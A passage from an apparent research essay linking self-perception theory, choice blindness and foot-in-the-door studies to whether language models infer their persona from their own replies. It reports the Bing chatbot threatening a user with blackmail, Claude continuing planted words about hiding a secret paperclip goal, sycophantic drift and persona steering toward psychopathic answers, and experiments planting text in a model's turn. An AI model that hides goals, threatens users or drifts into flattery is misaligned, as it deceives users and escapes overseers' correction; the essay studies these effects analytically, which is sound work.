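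People explained switched choices with about as much emotion, detail and confidence as real ones. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the switch but were too polite to mention it. When the researchers described a hypothetical experiment with switched photographs, 84 per cent of those who had noticed nothing said they would notice the switch.

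People have little reason to prefer one of two equally attractive faces, so inner cues should be weak. The researchers later tried the same trick with jam and tea, where the difference is easier to detect. People tasted or smelled two samples, chose one, then unknowingly tried the other and explained their choice. They detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

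People can invent a reason for a choice without changing their preference, so an important test of self-perception theory is what they prefer later. In 2014, Johansson and colleagues had participants choose between the same pairs of faces a second time and rate every face. Participants were more likely to choose a face they had originally rejected if the researchers had earlier presented it as their choice, and they rated it as more attractive. An existing preference can't explain this, because it would have led them to choose the same face as the first time.

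Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found similar changes in political opinions. They secretly changed some of people's answers to a questionnaire to indicate the opposite view. Some participants only had to confirm the altered answers, while others also had to give arguments for them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again later, their opinions had moved toward the false answers, and considerably further if they had given arguments. The first experiment had 140 participants, and a second with 232 produced the same results.

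The people who only confirmed an answer come close to what Bem described, since they learned what they had supposedly said and took it as their view. The larger change among those who gave arguments suggests that they also persuaded themselves. Self-perception may start the change, when a person infers which side he is on, and he may then find reasons that persuade him further.

### A vote by reflex

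Albarracin and Wyer (2000), in *The Cognitive Impact of Past Behavior*, went further and gave people a record of behaviour that reflected no real choice. They told students that a computer would flash statements about university policies too briefly to read, and asked them to follow their intuition and press a key for yes or no. They said the computer would interpret each response as an unconscious vote. In fact, the statement about the policy of interest, compulsory final exams in each student's main subject, never appeared. The researchers told half the students that they had voted for the exams and the other half that they had voted against them.

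The first experiment had 36 students, all of whom had earlier marked the midpoint of the scale when asked about the exams. After the false report, each gave an opinion on voting for the exams and then voted. Three more experiments varied the students' initial attitudes and how distracted they were while they answered.

These variations help to separate the possible explanations. Dissonance should occur only when the supposed vote conflicts with what a student already thought, whereas self-persuasion, which Albarracin and Wyer call biased scanning, can occur without that conflict. Distraction should weaken both, because they require the effort of searching for good or bad consequences of the exams. Self-perception requires little thought, so it should still occur despite distraction, as should a simpler process in which a person repeats an earlier decision, assuming there was a good reason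 for it, without consulting any attitude.

Albarracin and Wyer found that what students believed about their past vote on exams often influenced their next vote. Part of this influence came through their thoughts about the consequences of the exams, but the belief also directly affected their attitudes and votes, as self-perception theory would predict.

However, the students may not have treated the report as behaviour. A student with no opinion about exams might accept a computer's supposed reading of his unconscious reactions as he would accept a blood pressure reading. Bem's theory is about people who draw their own conclusions from what they did, but here the computer supplied the conclusion. Choice blindness is better evidence on this point because the participants had made a real choice and had to make sense of it themselves.

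### Small and large departures from an attitude

By the mid-1970s, psychologists had spent years looking for an experiment that would decide between dissonance and self-perception. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and self-perception*, proposed that both theories were right, but about different cases. They used an older distinction between the positions a person finds acceptable (the latitude of acceptance) and those the person finds objectionable (the latitude of rejection). A student who would like tuition fees to stay the same might accept a small rise to pay for the library but object to doubling them. If she argues for the small rise, she hasn't contradicted her view, and she may just infer that she favours higher fees a little more than she had thought. If she argues for doubling them, she has to resolve a conflict with her view, as dissonance theory describes.

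They tested this using the fact that only dissonance requires discomfort. Students agreed to write in support of a position that was either just inside their latitude of acceptance or in their latitude of rejection. Some could blame any unease on the small booth they worked in, much as people in Zanna and Cooper's earlier experiment could blame a pill. These students changed their attitudes when the position was acceptable, but when it was one they rejected, they changed no more than students who had little choice about writing.

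A drug experiment also provides evidence that discomfort plays a part in the large departures. Cooper, Zanna and Taves (1978) gave students a pill described as inactive, then had them write in favour of pardoning Richard Nixon. For some, the pill was a sedative or a stimulant. Among students who were free to refuse the essay, the sedative reduced the attitude change and the stimulant increased it. Self-perception theory doesn't explain this, because a sedative does not alter what a person wrote or why.

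Bem expected people to consult their behaviour when their inner cues were weak, whereas Fazio and colleagues divided self-perception from dissonance by how far the behaviour was from the person's attitude. The two criteria often agree, because people with vague opinions tend to find more positions acceptable. But a tax accountant may have a precise opinion about the right rate of sales tax and still find a rate one point higher acceptable. If she argues for the higher rate, her case falls under self-perception by Fazio and colleagues' criterion, but by Bem's she seems to have no need to look at her behaviour.

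The 39-laboratory replication of the essay experiment fits neither theory well. Most of the students strongly opposed the policy, so it was probably in their latitude of rejection, where dissonance should operate, yet free choice made no detectable difference. This is also a problem for Bem's self-perception theory, which predicts that people will discount an essay they were ordered to write. Free choice might have made no difference because even the students who had it also had a sufficient outside reason to write, since the committee needed their arguments, but then they should have discounted their essays too, and writing them still had an effect.

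Bem would also expect behaviour to matter least when opinions are firm. None of the students in the replication argued for a position close to their own, so it did not test the small departures from a person's own view to which Fazio and colleagues had applied self-perception theory.

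## Whether a model infers its character from its own output

Bem proposed that people infer what they think from what they have done. A language model may similarly infer from its earlier replies which persona is speaking, and continue as that persona would.

The claim that a model infers its character from its own output is stronger than the claim of self-conditioning, because it requires earlier output to affect later output through an estimate of character. If so, an assistant that has gushed over a wedding speech should also become more likely to flatter on other subjects. A remark should also have less effect if the user asked for it, because it is then weaker evidence of the assistant's character.

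### Roles that take shape as the model plays them

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chatbot as playing a part. The company that runs it opens the transcript with a short description of a character, and the model continues the transcript as that character might. Because the description is short, the conversation soon adds to it or overrides it, and the part changes. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened one user with blackmail and professed love for another. Shanahan and colleagues point out that stories are full of love triangles, so a conversation that resembles one can lead a model to play the rejected lover.

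An actor usually knows who he is playing before he goes on stage. According to Shanahan and colleagues, a model is more like an improviser, with a range of characters that fit the text so far and a narrower range after each new line. They compare this to the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and answers questions about it. A model told to think of an object need not settle on one, and can simply give answers that are consistent with its earlier answers. If it finally names a teapot and the user asks for that last reply again, it may name a thimble, which fits the answers just as well. (A model that writes hidden reasoning could note down an object at the start.)

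When a man in Bem's theory infers from his eating habits that he likes brown bread, he may be right or wrong, because he already had some liking or dislike for it. An important difference is that an assistant's first blunt remark may be produced by chance in sampling, with no blunt character behind it. Once the remark is in the transcript, it can still affect the following text as if it had come from a blunt character.

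Shanahan and colleagues mainly discussed models before the further training that turns them into assistants. Marks and colleagues apply the idea to finished assistants, in what they call the persona selection model. To predict what a model will learn from an example reply, they ask what sort of character would have written it. For instance, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer would. That training changed the model's weights, but one can ask the same question about text in the context window.

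In one demonstration, Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". Claude continued with "making paperclips" and planned how to hide this, then gave the user a harmless answer. Paperclips are the stock example in writing about AI systems that take over the world, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had encouraged this particular goal. The model seems to have continued as an AI with a secret goal would. But this is a single transcript, and the planted words left the model little choice but to name a goal.

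### A pattern without a character

A simpler explanation is that the model just continues a pattern, which doesn't require it to estimate a character. Shanahan and colleagues themselves attribute role play to a model's ability to "carry on in the same vein" after a few examples.

As with the model that reads a page of wrong sums, the two explanations differ in what else should change. An assistant that continues as a blunt person should apologise less and skip the pleasantries, as well as make more blunt remarks. But if bluntness and a lack of apologies often occur together in the training text, a model could continue both as one broad pattern, and it would then be hard to tell that pattern from a character by behaviour alone.

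Marks and colleagues cite two sources of evidence from inside models. Wang and others studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly harmful after narrow training. One component of these models' internal activity was stronger than before, and it also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Chen and others studied internal directions that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Both training and examples of a trait in the context window can strengthen the corresponding direction. So at least some changes that begin with examples in the text involve a representation of the trait that the model also uses for other people and characters.

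Some assistant behaviour doesn't look like that of any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that the sum was correct, told the user it was incorrect, and then said it was correct after all. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was combining two inconsistent ideas of the assistant, one in which it knows arithmetic and one in which it says no to questions of this kind. A bias towards the word "no" would also explain the answer. If the persona account can accommodate such an answer, it is hard to say which behaviour would count against it.

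### Two personas and a blunt remark

The idea becomes more precise with numbers. Suppose the assistant can be either blunt or tactful, and before it has written anything the model gives the blunt persona a probability of 0.1. A blunt assistant makes a blunt remark in any given reply with probability 0.8, and a tactful one with probability 0.2. (All these numbers are invented.) The chance of a blunt remark in the first reply is therefore

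$$0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.26$$

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the assistant is blunt, given a blunt remark, is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.26} = \frac{0.08}{0.26} \approx 0.31$$

If the reply contains no blunt remark, the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.74} = \frac{0.02}{0.74} \approx 0.03$$

So a single remark triples the estimate. But a first reply without one is almost three times as likely, and the average over both outcomes is

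$$0.26 \times \frac{0.08}{0.26} + 0.74 \times \frac{0.02}{0.74} = 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10$$

On average, then, neither the model's own reply nor any later one changes its estimate. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale.

The estimate still changes a great deal within individual conversations. Out of 100 conversations of ten replies each, about 87 would end with the estimate below 0.01, about 9 with it above 0.96, and about 4 with it in between. The average would still be 0.1. An ideal predictor therefore usually settles into one persona or the other, partly through the luck of its early replies, but on average its conversations don't become blunter or more tactful.

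This limits what persona inference can explain. It could make two conversations with the same opening turn out very differently. But if assistants become more flattering in most long conversations, the cause must be something other than an ideal predictor's inference from its own freely sampled replies.

The user is an obvious candidate. Suppose a user asks for a blunt remark in each of the first three replies and gets one every time. If the model treats these remarks as if they were unprompted, each multiplies the odds that the assistant is blunt by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The odds start at 1 to 9, so they become

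$$\frac{1}{9} \times 4^3 = \frac{64}{9}$$

which is a probability of 0.88. The chance of a blunt remark in the next reply, when nobody has asked for one, rises from 0.26 to 0.73. Every user who made these requests would push the estimate the same way, so the changes would no longer average out.

A better calculation would give the remarks less weight, because almost any assistant will be blunt on request. Bem's observers seem to have similarly discounted praise that someone was paid to give. If a blunt assistant complies with probability 0.95 and a tactful one with probability 0.90, three blunt remarks made on request raise the estimated probability that the assistant is blunt only from 0.10 to 0.12.

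Models may only partly discount assigned writing as evidence about themselves, since GPT-4o's ratings of Putin moved a good deal even when Lehr and colleagues had assigned the essay. But those ratings measured an opinion, which an essay can change through its arguments without implying anything about the writer's character.

### When the average moves

The average stays at 0.1 only if the software draws replies with exactly the probabilities that the model gives them. If the software always took the more probable reply, the assistant would never make a blunt remark, and after three replies the estimate would be about 0.002. Software that only favours likelier words would probably lower the average too, but by less. Chat services often use such settings, which could keep an assistant close to its usual persona.

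The model also has to give its replies the right weight. In this example, if it overreacted to the first reply by counting it as two separate replies of the same kind, the average estimate after that reply would be 0.17, a drift towards the rarer persona. If it underreacted by giving the reply half its proper weight on the logarithmic scale, the average would be 0.09, a drift away from that persona.

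Another assumption is that the persona stays the same throughout. If it can change, an ideal predictor should give more weight to recent replies. This would be consistent with how the insider-trading broker became an ordinary assistant again after some practical questions. But if a model had formed a firm estimate of its persona from many replies, the latest user message should affect it less than Lu and colleagues found.

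Finally, users have to behave as the model predicts. Suppose many users thank the assistant for praise and argue when it criticizes them. An ideal predictor would allow for these reactions if it had predicted them. If it hadn't, they could shift its estimate in the same direction in one conversation after another.

### Coin flips that the model invents

Researchers can test the averaging result by letting a model continue a sequence and checking whether its predictions change on average. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, illustrate why this matters with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of its 100 patients and uses a language model to generate the other 50. The generated results add no new information about the drug. If including them shifts the model's prediction for the next patient on average, the model has treated its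 own output as real data. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

In their simplest experiment, Falck and colleagues gave models the results of 50 flips of a coin that came up heads with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The models then continued the sequence many times, for either 25 or 100 more flips. The researchers compared these continuations with those of a standard Bayesian predictor that had seen the same 50 flips.

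Over 25 flips, most models stayed within the range Falck and colleagues would expect from such a predictor, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100 flips, the models strayed outside it more often. They did worse on other kinds of data. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly, even though the continuation was only half as long as the original sequence. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated when the data were written descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease.

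A small chance of error at each step could explain why long sequences are worse, because it adds up, as it did in the running sum. After an error, the model continues from a sequence that an ideal predictor might not have produced.

The largest version of GPT-3 did better on the coin task than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that training the later models to follow instructions may have caused the difference. If so, the training that gives an assistant its persona may also make it worse at predicting its own text. However, the models in this study are now old, and the task didn't involve personality. Given these results, one can't assume that a real model's changes average out, but the results don't show which way an assistant's character would move.

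### Answers that match a personality

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to character in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They put up to 128 short exchanges in Llama 3.1 8B's context. In each, the user asked whether the assistant would say a certain statement, such as one about doing whatever it takes to get what it wants, and the assistant answered yes or no as a person with a particular trait would. Of the five main personas, three were psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic, one held that morality is empty, and one held that life has no meaning. They then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question as the persona would.

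Half the statements called for a yes and half for a no, so to match the persona the model had to relate each answer to the statement's content rather than repeat one word.

The probability of an answer that fitted the persona followed an S-shaped curve. It rose slowly at first, then quickly as it passed one half, and finally levelled off. Bigelow and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity directly, by adding or subtracting a direction that corresponded to the persona. Adding it meant that the model needed fewer examples to take on the persona, and subtracting it meant that the model needed more. A single formula describes both effects:

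$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + am$$

P is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, N is the number of examples, and b is the model's starting tendency. γ is the weight of the first example, and the exponent α determines how quickly further examples lose weight. The last term is the effect of the internal change, which has strength m.

With no internal change and α at zero, this is the calculation for the blunt assistant, in which every remark adds the same amount to the log odds. In Llama, later examples added less. If α were 0.5 for the blunt assistant, three remarks would count as about 1.7 (√3) and would raise the estimate to 0.55 instead of 0.88.

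Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to some strengths of the internal change and used it to predict the others. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula also predicted how many examples would be needed before the persona's answers became more likely than not (r = 0.97). The curve's shape means that an assistant could show little change for a long time and then change quickly, which a short test might miss.

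But the curve isn't specific to persona inference. Bigelow and colleagues found similar results in a task with no persona, where the model had to learn scrambled sentiment labels for sentences from financial news. The model may have been learning a rule from examples in that task, and it could have learned a rule for answering as a narcissist in the same way. The researchers also wrote the assistant's replies themselves, so the experiment tests the effect of text labelled as the assistant's. It doesn't show what happens when a model's own replies accumulate.

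It also doesn't show how far the effect spreads, because the questions that followed the narcissistic answers were still about narcissism. The persona account makes the broader prediction that examples of one kind of bad behaviour should lead to other kinds. Marks and colleagues describe such an effect from training on insecure code. To test for it within a conversation, researchers could fill the transcript with replies that show one fault, such as careless medical advice, and then ask about unrelated matters such as money or friendship. They would also need a version in which the user had openly asked for careless advice. A model that infers its character from its replies should misbehave less in that version, even though the bad replies are the same.

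### Its own answer or another model's

If a model treats its earlier replies as evidence about who is speaking, it should matter whether those replies are labelled as its own. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested this by asking Gemma 3 12B which of two figures was the latitude of a given city. In the next turn they introduced another language model, with a stated accuracy of between 50 and 100 per cent. That model's answer matched Gemma's, contradicted it or was hidden. Gemma then made its final choice, with its original answer still visible in half the cases and replaced with "xx" in the other half.

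This comparison is possible only with a model, because a person would remember his first answer.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When the other model disagreed, these rates rose to 85 per cent with the first answer hidden and 39 per cent with it visible. Gemma never changed a visible answer when the other model's answer was concealed. Seeing its first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

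Kumaran and colleagues then ruled out some simple explanations. To test whether Gemma was just copying, they asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the visible answer in 74.5 per cent of cases, compared with 8.8 per cent when the visible answer was its own, so its response still depended on the question. To test whether Gemma simply gives more weight to text in the prompt than to facts it learned in training, they invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt. Seeing its answer made about as much difference as before.

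In the most relevant test, Gemma was told that the original answer had come from a different language model of similar size. The table shows how often the final answer differed from the original.

| | Original answer visible | Original answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own answer | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Gemma's own answer, invented cities | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Answer attributed to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

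Showing Gemma the answer made no significant difference when it was told that the answer was someone else's. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has a drive to stay consistent with its own answers.

The result is good evidence that attribution matters, but "drive" may be too strong a word. In ordinary text, a person who has said that a city lies at 25 degrees north will usually say so again, while another speaker may well disagree. A model that had learned this pattern would stick to answers under its own label without any attachment to them. This behavior would still fit the persona account, because the model would be continuing as a character who holds a certain belief, but it would also fit a model that had learned only that speakers tend to repeat themselves.

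The other model's answer had no effect at all, which is also strange. In the rest of the study, Gemma was very responsive to another model's advice, and reacted to disagreement about two and a half times as strongly as an ideal reasoner would. An answer from a similar model should have been at least weak evidence about the city. Perhaps Gemma ignored it because the prompt didn't include an accuracy figure for it, or perhaps the new wording changed how Gemma approached the task.

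The finding seems to conflict with Nam and colleagues' result that wrong answers did equal harm whether they were labelled as the user's or the assistant's. But assistants tend to go along with their users, so moving an answer to the user's turn removes any influence from the model treating it as its own and adds pressure to agree with the user. Cummins and colleagues' experiment has the same problem. Attributing the answer to an absent third party avoids it.

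### Words put in the model's mouth

A model may also be able to tell when a reply attributed to it is not its own. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on several versions of Claude. The prompt gave Claude a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Lindsey then filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's answer and asked whether Claude had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. Claude usually said it was an accident.

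Claude could have reached this answer by rereading the sentence and noticing that "bread" was an unlikely response. Or it could have checked what remained of its earlier processing, which contained no plan to say "bread". To separate these possibilities, Lindsey added a pattern to Claude's internal activity while it read the original sentence. The pattern had been recorded when the model was about to talk about bread. If Claude was checking its earlier processing, it should now find something there that matched the word.

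After this change, Claude disowned the planted word less often. It sometimes made up a reason for having said the word, much as people in the choice blindness experiments explained choices they hadn't made. For "bread", it began to give a reason, then withdrew it because the reason was so odd.

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 combinations of sentence and word, and added the pattern for a different word as a control, to check that the disturbance alone was not responsible. Claude accepted the planted word only if the pattern for that word was there before the answer. Adding it afterwards, while Claude read the question about whether it had meant to say the word, did not have a similar effect. A general preoccupation with bread would have made the answer seem natural whenever the preoccupation began. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and many of the other versions showed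 it to some degree.

The change may still have worked by altering how Claude understood the sentence, so that "bread" seemed a natural response. Lindsey checked that Claude could still copy the sentence correctly with the pattern present, which makes a misreading less likely. But a person can copy a sentence accurately while thinking about bread for some other reason. Lindsey also used only one or a few versions of each prompt, and stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable in current models.

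Lindsey does not count it as introspection when a model infers its own state from what it has written. For example, a model might notice that its recent replies look strange and conclude that someone has manipulated it. Bem thought people learn about themselves in a very similar way. In the experiment with planted words, by contrast, Claude seems to have used information that an observer with only the transcript would not have. If that information works like Bem's inner cues, a model might judge a reply from the transcript only when its earlier processing gives no clear answer.

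The ability to disown a reply would affect persona inference, because a reply that somebody else planted says little about the assistant's character. Suppose one reply in 100 is planted, and a certain strange remark appears in a tenth of planted replies but in only one in 1,000 of the assistant's own. The probability that this remark was planted is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.1}{0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.50$$

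If a blunt remark is equally common in planted replies but the assistant itself makes it 26 per cent of the time, the probability that it was planted is only about 0.004. The model therefore has no reason to disregard it.

Models don't always use their ability to recognise text they didn't write. GPT-5.2 apologised for unrelated text that Huang and colleagues had inserted under its label, and Claude Opus 4 went along with the beginning of a thought about a secret goal when it was given one. Nobody had asked either model whether the text was its own, whereas Lindsey had mentioned the possibility of an accident when questioning the model.

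A model that checked whether it had written each earlier reply would still get little protection from ordinary drift. When an assistant gradually becomes more flattering, it does write each reply, and each one is fairly likely given the replies before it. Its earlier processing would match the transcript, so the check would not flag any of them. Such checks would also complicate experiments that plant text to imitate a model's own output, because a model that partly recognises the text as foreign may respond to it less than if it had written the same words itself.

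## Foot-in-the-door and commitment in people

When an assistant drifts into flattery, each reply may be only slightly warmer than the one before. Door-to-door salesmen rely on a similar progression, called the foot-in-the-door effect, in which customers who first agree to something trivial may end up buying something they would have refused if asked at the start.

### Soap surveys and road signs

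Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the first experiments on the foot-in-the-door effect in 1966. In their first study, they telephoned housewives in California and asked each to let several men into her home to list and classify all her household products. Of the women who received only this request, 22 per cent agreed, compared with 53 per cent of those who had answered a few questions about the soaps they used when the same organisation called a few days earlier.

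The first call might have worked just by making the organisation familiar, so Freedman and Fraser added two more groups. In one, the women agreed to answer the questions, but the caller said he was only signing people up and did not ask them. In the other, he only described the organisation. Later, 33 per cent of the first group and 28 per cent of the second agreed to the visit, neither significantly more than the 22 per cent among women who had received no first call. Familiarity therefore seems to explain little of the effect. Answering the questions seems to have mattered more than agreeing to answer them, but each group had only 36 women, so the difference is seven people.

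In the second study, they asked householders to put up a large sign in the front yard telling motorists to drive carefully. Two weeks earlier, a different person, with no apparent connection to the one asking about the sign, had asked most of them for something much smaller.

| First request | Number of people | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|---|
| Small sign about safe driving | 25 | 76.0% |
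| Petition about safe driving | 23 | 47.8% |
| Small sign about keeping California beautiful | 21 | 47.6% |
| Petition about keeping California beautiful | 19 | 47.4% |
| None | 24 | 16.7% |

Surprisingly, people first asked to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful were nearly three times as likely to accept the sign as those who had received no earlier request, even though the topic, the task and the person asking had all changed. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant the first request come to see themselves as people who agree to strangers' requests and support good causes. Bem developed this idea into self-perception theory soon afterwards.

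However, both causes were public-spirited, so the result doesn't show that granting any favour makes people more likely to grant any other. The groups were also small, with nine people out of 19 agreeing in one and four out of 24 in the other.

### The size of the effect

Later experimenters found the effect in many settings. For example, Schwarzwald, Bizman and Raz (1983) asked people to sign a petition about funding a social club for disabled people, and almost everyone did. Two weeks later, these people were more likely to give money than people who had not been asked to sign.

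But the effect is small on average. Beaman and colleagues (1983) combined the experiments of the first decade and a half and found a weak effect, with nearly half of the experiments showing no effect or the opposite effect. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, put the correlation between receiving the small request and granting the large one at 0.17, even under the best conditions. If about half of all participants agree to the large request, a correlation of 0.17 means that roughly 58 per cent of those who received the small request first agree, compared with 42 per cent of those who did not. The correlation was about 0.32 in Freedman and Fraser's first study and about 0.59 in the best condition of their second.

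An experiment needs about 135 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.17. Freedman and Fraser had at most 36 in each group. Many experiments this small will miss an effect this weak, and those that detect it will tend to overestimate its size.

Direct replications have given mixed results. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski's *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (2019) reports repeating the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and 2013. Making a small request first increased compliance in Ukraine in 2003, but not in Poland. In 2013 it had no significant effect in either country, and people were less compliant overall than in 2003. The researchers attribute the results to how closely the procedure resembles ordinary life. If that is right, the effect could fade as people become warier of strangers' requests. But chance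 could also explain why a weak effect appeared in only one of the four experiments.

The opposite sequence, called the door-in-the-face technique, works about as well. The requester asks for something large, is refused, and then asks for something smaller. Dillard and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15, though only when the second request followed quickly. This result is hard to explain with a simple version of self-perception theory, because someone who has just refused to help should conclude that he is unhelpful. If he does, something else must outweigh that conclusion, such as a feeling that he should compromise a little because the requester has.

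### Evidence that people see themselves differently

If people infer from doing a favour that they are helpful, a good outside reason for doing it, such as payment, should weaken the inference. Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir (1979) telephoned people and asked them to discuss pedestrian safety for five minutes, offering half of them $1.50. Two days later, a different caller asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. Of those who had taken part in the first discussion without pay, 64 per cent agreed, compared with 33 per cent of those who were offered money and 45 per cent of those who received no first call.

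The theory predicts the difference between the paid and unpaid groups. But discounting should only cancel the effect of the first favour, leaving the paid group at about 45 per cent. Some paid participants may have come to expect payment for answering questions, which would have made the interview a worse offer than the first.

In an experiment by Uranowitz (1975), a man in a supermarket asked women to watch his shopping bag for a few minutes while he looked for something he had lost. He told some that it was a dollar bill and others that it was his wallet. Shortly after he collected his bag, each woman saw a parcel fall out of another shopper's bag. Eighty per cent of the women who had been told about a dollar pointed this out, compared with 45 per cent of those told about a wallet and 35 per cent of those who had not been asked to watch a bag. The favour was the same in both cases, but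 almost anyone would help a man who had lost his wallet. Nobody asked the women to point out the parcel, so they were not simply finding it hard to refuse a request.

Eisenberg, Cialdini, McCreath and Shell (1987) tested self-perception theory on children, because those under seven don't seem able to draw conclusions about their own character from their actions. The experimenters gave the children six coupons they could exchange for toys, then asked them to give one up for poor children. A day or two later, the children could either play with attractive toys or sort coloured paper for children in hospital. The earlier gift had no effect on five- and six-year-olds, an effect just short of significance on seven- and eight-year-olds, and a clear effect on ten- and eleven-year-olds. This fits self-perception theory, but older children also understand better that people expect them to be consistent.

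### Evidence that they do not

A more direct test measures whether people's view of themselves changes. In a study by Dillard (1990), people who had addressed envelopes for an environmental group later had more favourable attitudes to protecting the environment than people who had not. They were also more willing to spend several hours building a hiking trail. But Dillard measured attitudes in some people and willingness in others, so the study can't show whether those whose attitudes changed were the ones who agreed to build the trail.

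Gorassini and Olson (1995) measured self-perception and compliance in the same people. Participants spent five to ten minutes helping to prepare an experiment, rated how altruistic they were, and were then asked to take part in a long study. On average, helping raised both their ratings of themselves and their willingness to take part. But those who had come to see themselves as more altruistic were no more likely to agree than people who had not helped. The increase in compliance came from people whose view of themselves had not changed.

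This is strong evidence against a changed self-image causing the effect, at least if a questionnaire can detect the change. Gamian-Wilk still defends the self-perception explanation in *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, and proposes that there may be two foot-in-the-door strategies that work in different ways.

The length of the delay is also a problem for the self-perception explanation. In the two weeks between signing a petition and being asked to put up a sign, a person receives many other requests and refuses some of them. If signing the petition makes her think she is helpful, ignoring a charity collector the next day should make her think the opposite. Her view of herself would then change several times a week, but people's views of themselves are fairly stable. Perhaps she doesn't think about why she is signing the petition, just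 as she wouldn't wonder why she had told someone the time. She might think about it only when a similar but larger request makes her hesitate and look back. Self-perception would then happen at the second request, so the effect should depend partly on how easily she remembers the first.

Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, found the effect in students with a clear and stable view of themselves. Those who had signed a letter supporting aid for the homeless were more willing a few days later to help with a food drive. Perhaps a clear view of themselves made it easier to hold on to what they had concluded from signing. Bem's theory alone might seem to predict a stronger effect in people who are unsure of themselves, since they have more reason to consult their behaviour.

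### Consistency, norms and the person asking

People may also remember the first favour and not want to act inconsistently with it, which would not require them to change their view of themselves. Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) measured how much people valued consistency, then asked them by telephone to complete a 50-item questionnaire. Some answered three quick questions about television first. Among people who valued consistency highly, this raised agreement from 50 to 66 per cent. Among the others, it made almost no difference, with 71 per cent agreeing without the quick questions and 68 per cent with them.

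A preference for consistency predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak. The 16-point increase comes from groups of about 50 people, and a difference at least that large would appear about one time in ten if the quick questions had no effect.

The first favour may instead change how people think about helping in general. Rittle (1981) arranged for people waiting for an experiment to come across a child struggling with a vending machine. Those who helped did not rate themselves as significantly more altruistic than people who had not met the child, but they were less worried that helping a stranger would lead to trouble. However, most of them helped before the child asked, whereas foot-in-the-door studies usually begin with a request. Harris (1972) suggested that the first favour reminds people of the norm that they should help those in need.

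Politeness is a simpler explanation when both requests come in the same conversation. In a study by Guéguen, Joule and colleagues (2013), a young woman asked men in the street to take home a 45-item questionnaire about food. Thirty per cent agreed when this was the only request. Of those who had first answered eight short questions about household jobs, 60 per cent agreed when the questions led them to say no each time, and 83 per cent when the questions led them to say yes. The men who kept saying no had still granted a small favour by answering, so this may be a foot-in-the-door effect. But they had also talked with the woman for about a minute, which makes it more awkward to refuse. A fair comparison would include men who had talked with her for as long without doing her a favour.

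Politeness towards one person can't explain all the results, because the effect also occurs when someone new makes the second request. Dolinski (2000) had a man stop passers-by and ask the way to a street that did not exist. They could only think for a moment and apologise. About a hundred metres further on, a woman asked them to watch her bag while she visited a friend. Fifty-eight per cent agreed, compared with 34 per cent of people who had not met the man. Trying to help the man, even unsuccessfully, was apparently enough to make people more likely to agree.

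The relationship with the requester can also make people less likely to agree to a second request. *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999) varied whether the large request came immediately or two days later, and whether the same person or someone new made it. Three of the four combinations increased compliance. When the same person made the second request immediately, people were less likely to agree than if they had received only the large request. They may have felt that they had done their share, or that the requester was taking advantage of them. But compliance rose among the men with the food questionnaire, who also received both requests from one person within minutes, so the reversal must depend on something else as well.

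Burger (1999) reviewed the experiments in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* and argued that the first request can set off several processes at once, including self-perception, consistency, commitment, conformity and resistance to pressure. Whether compliance with the next request rises or falls depends on which processes are strongest. The effect tends to be larger when people carry out the first request rather than just agree to it, when it takes some effort, and when the requester tells them how helpful they are. It can disappear when people are paid or learn that few others granted the first request.

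This account explains a mixed set of results, but almost any result would fit some combination of processes, so it would be more convincing if it predicted a failure in advance. Findings on the similarity between requests illustrate the difficulty. In Freedman and Fraser's second study, compliance was highest when both the topic and the task were the same. But *Compliance in the foot-in-the-door technique as a function of issue similarity* (1976) reports that it made no difference whether the two requests concerned the same issue, although the researchers had predicted an effect only when they did.

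### Three kinds of commitment

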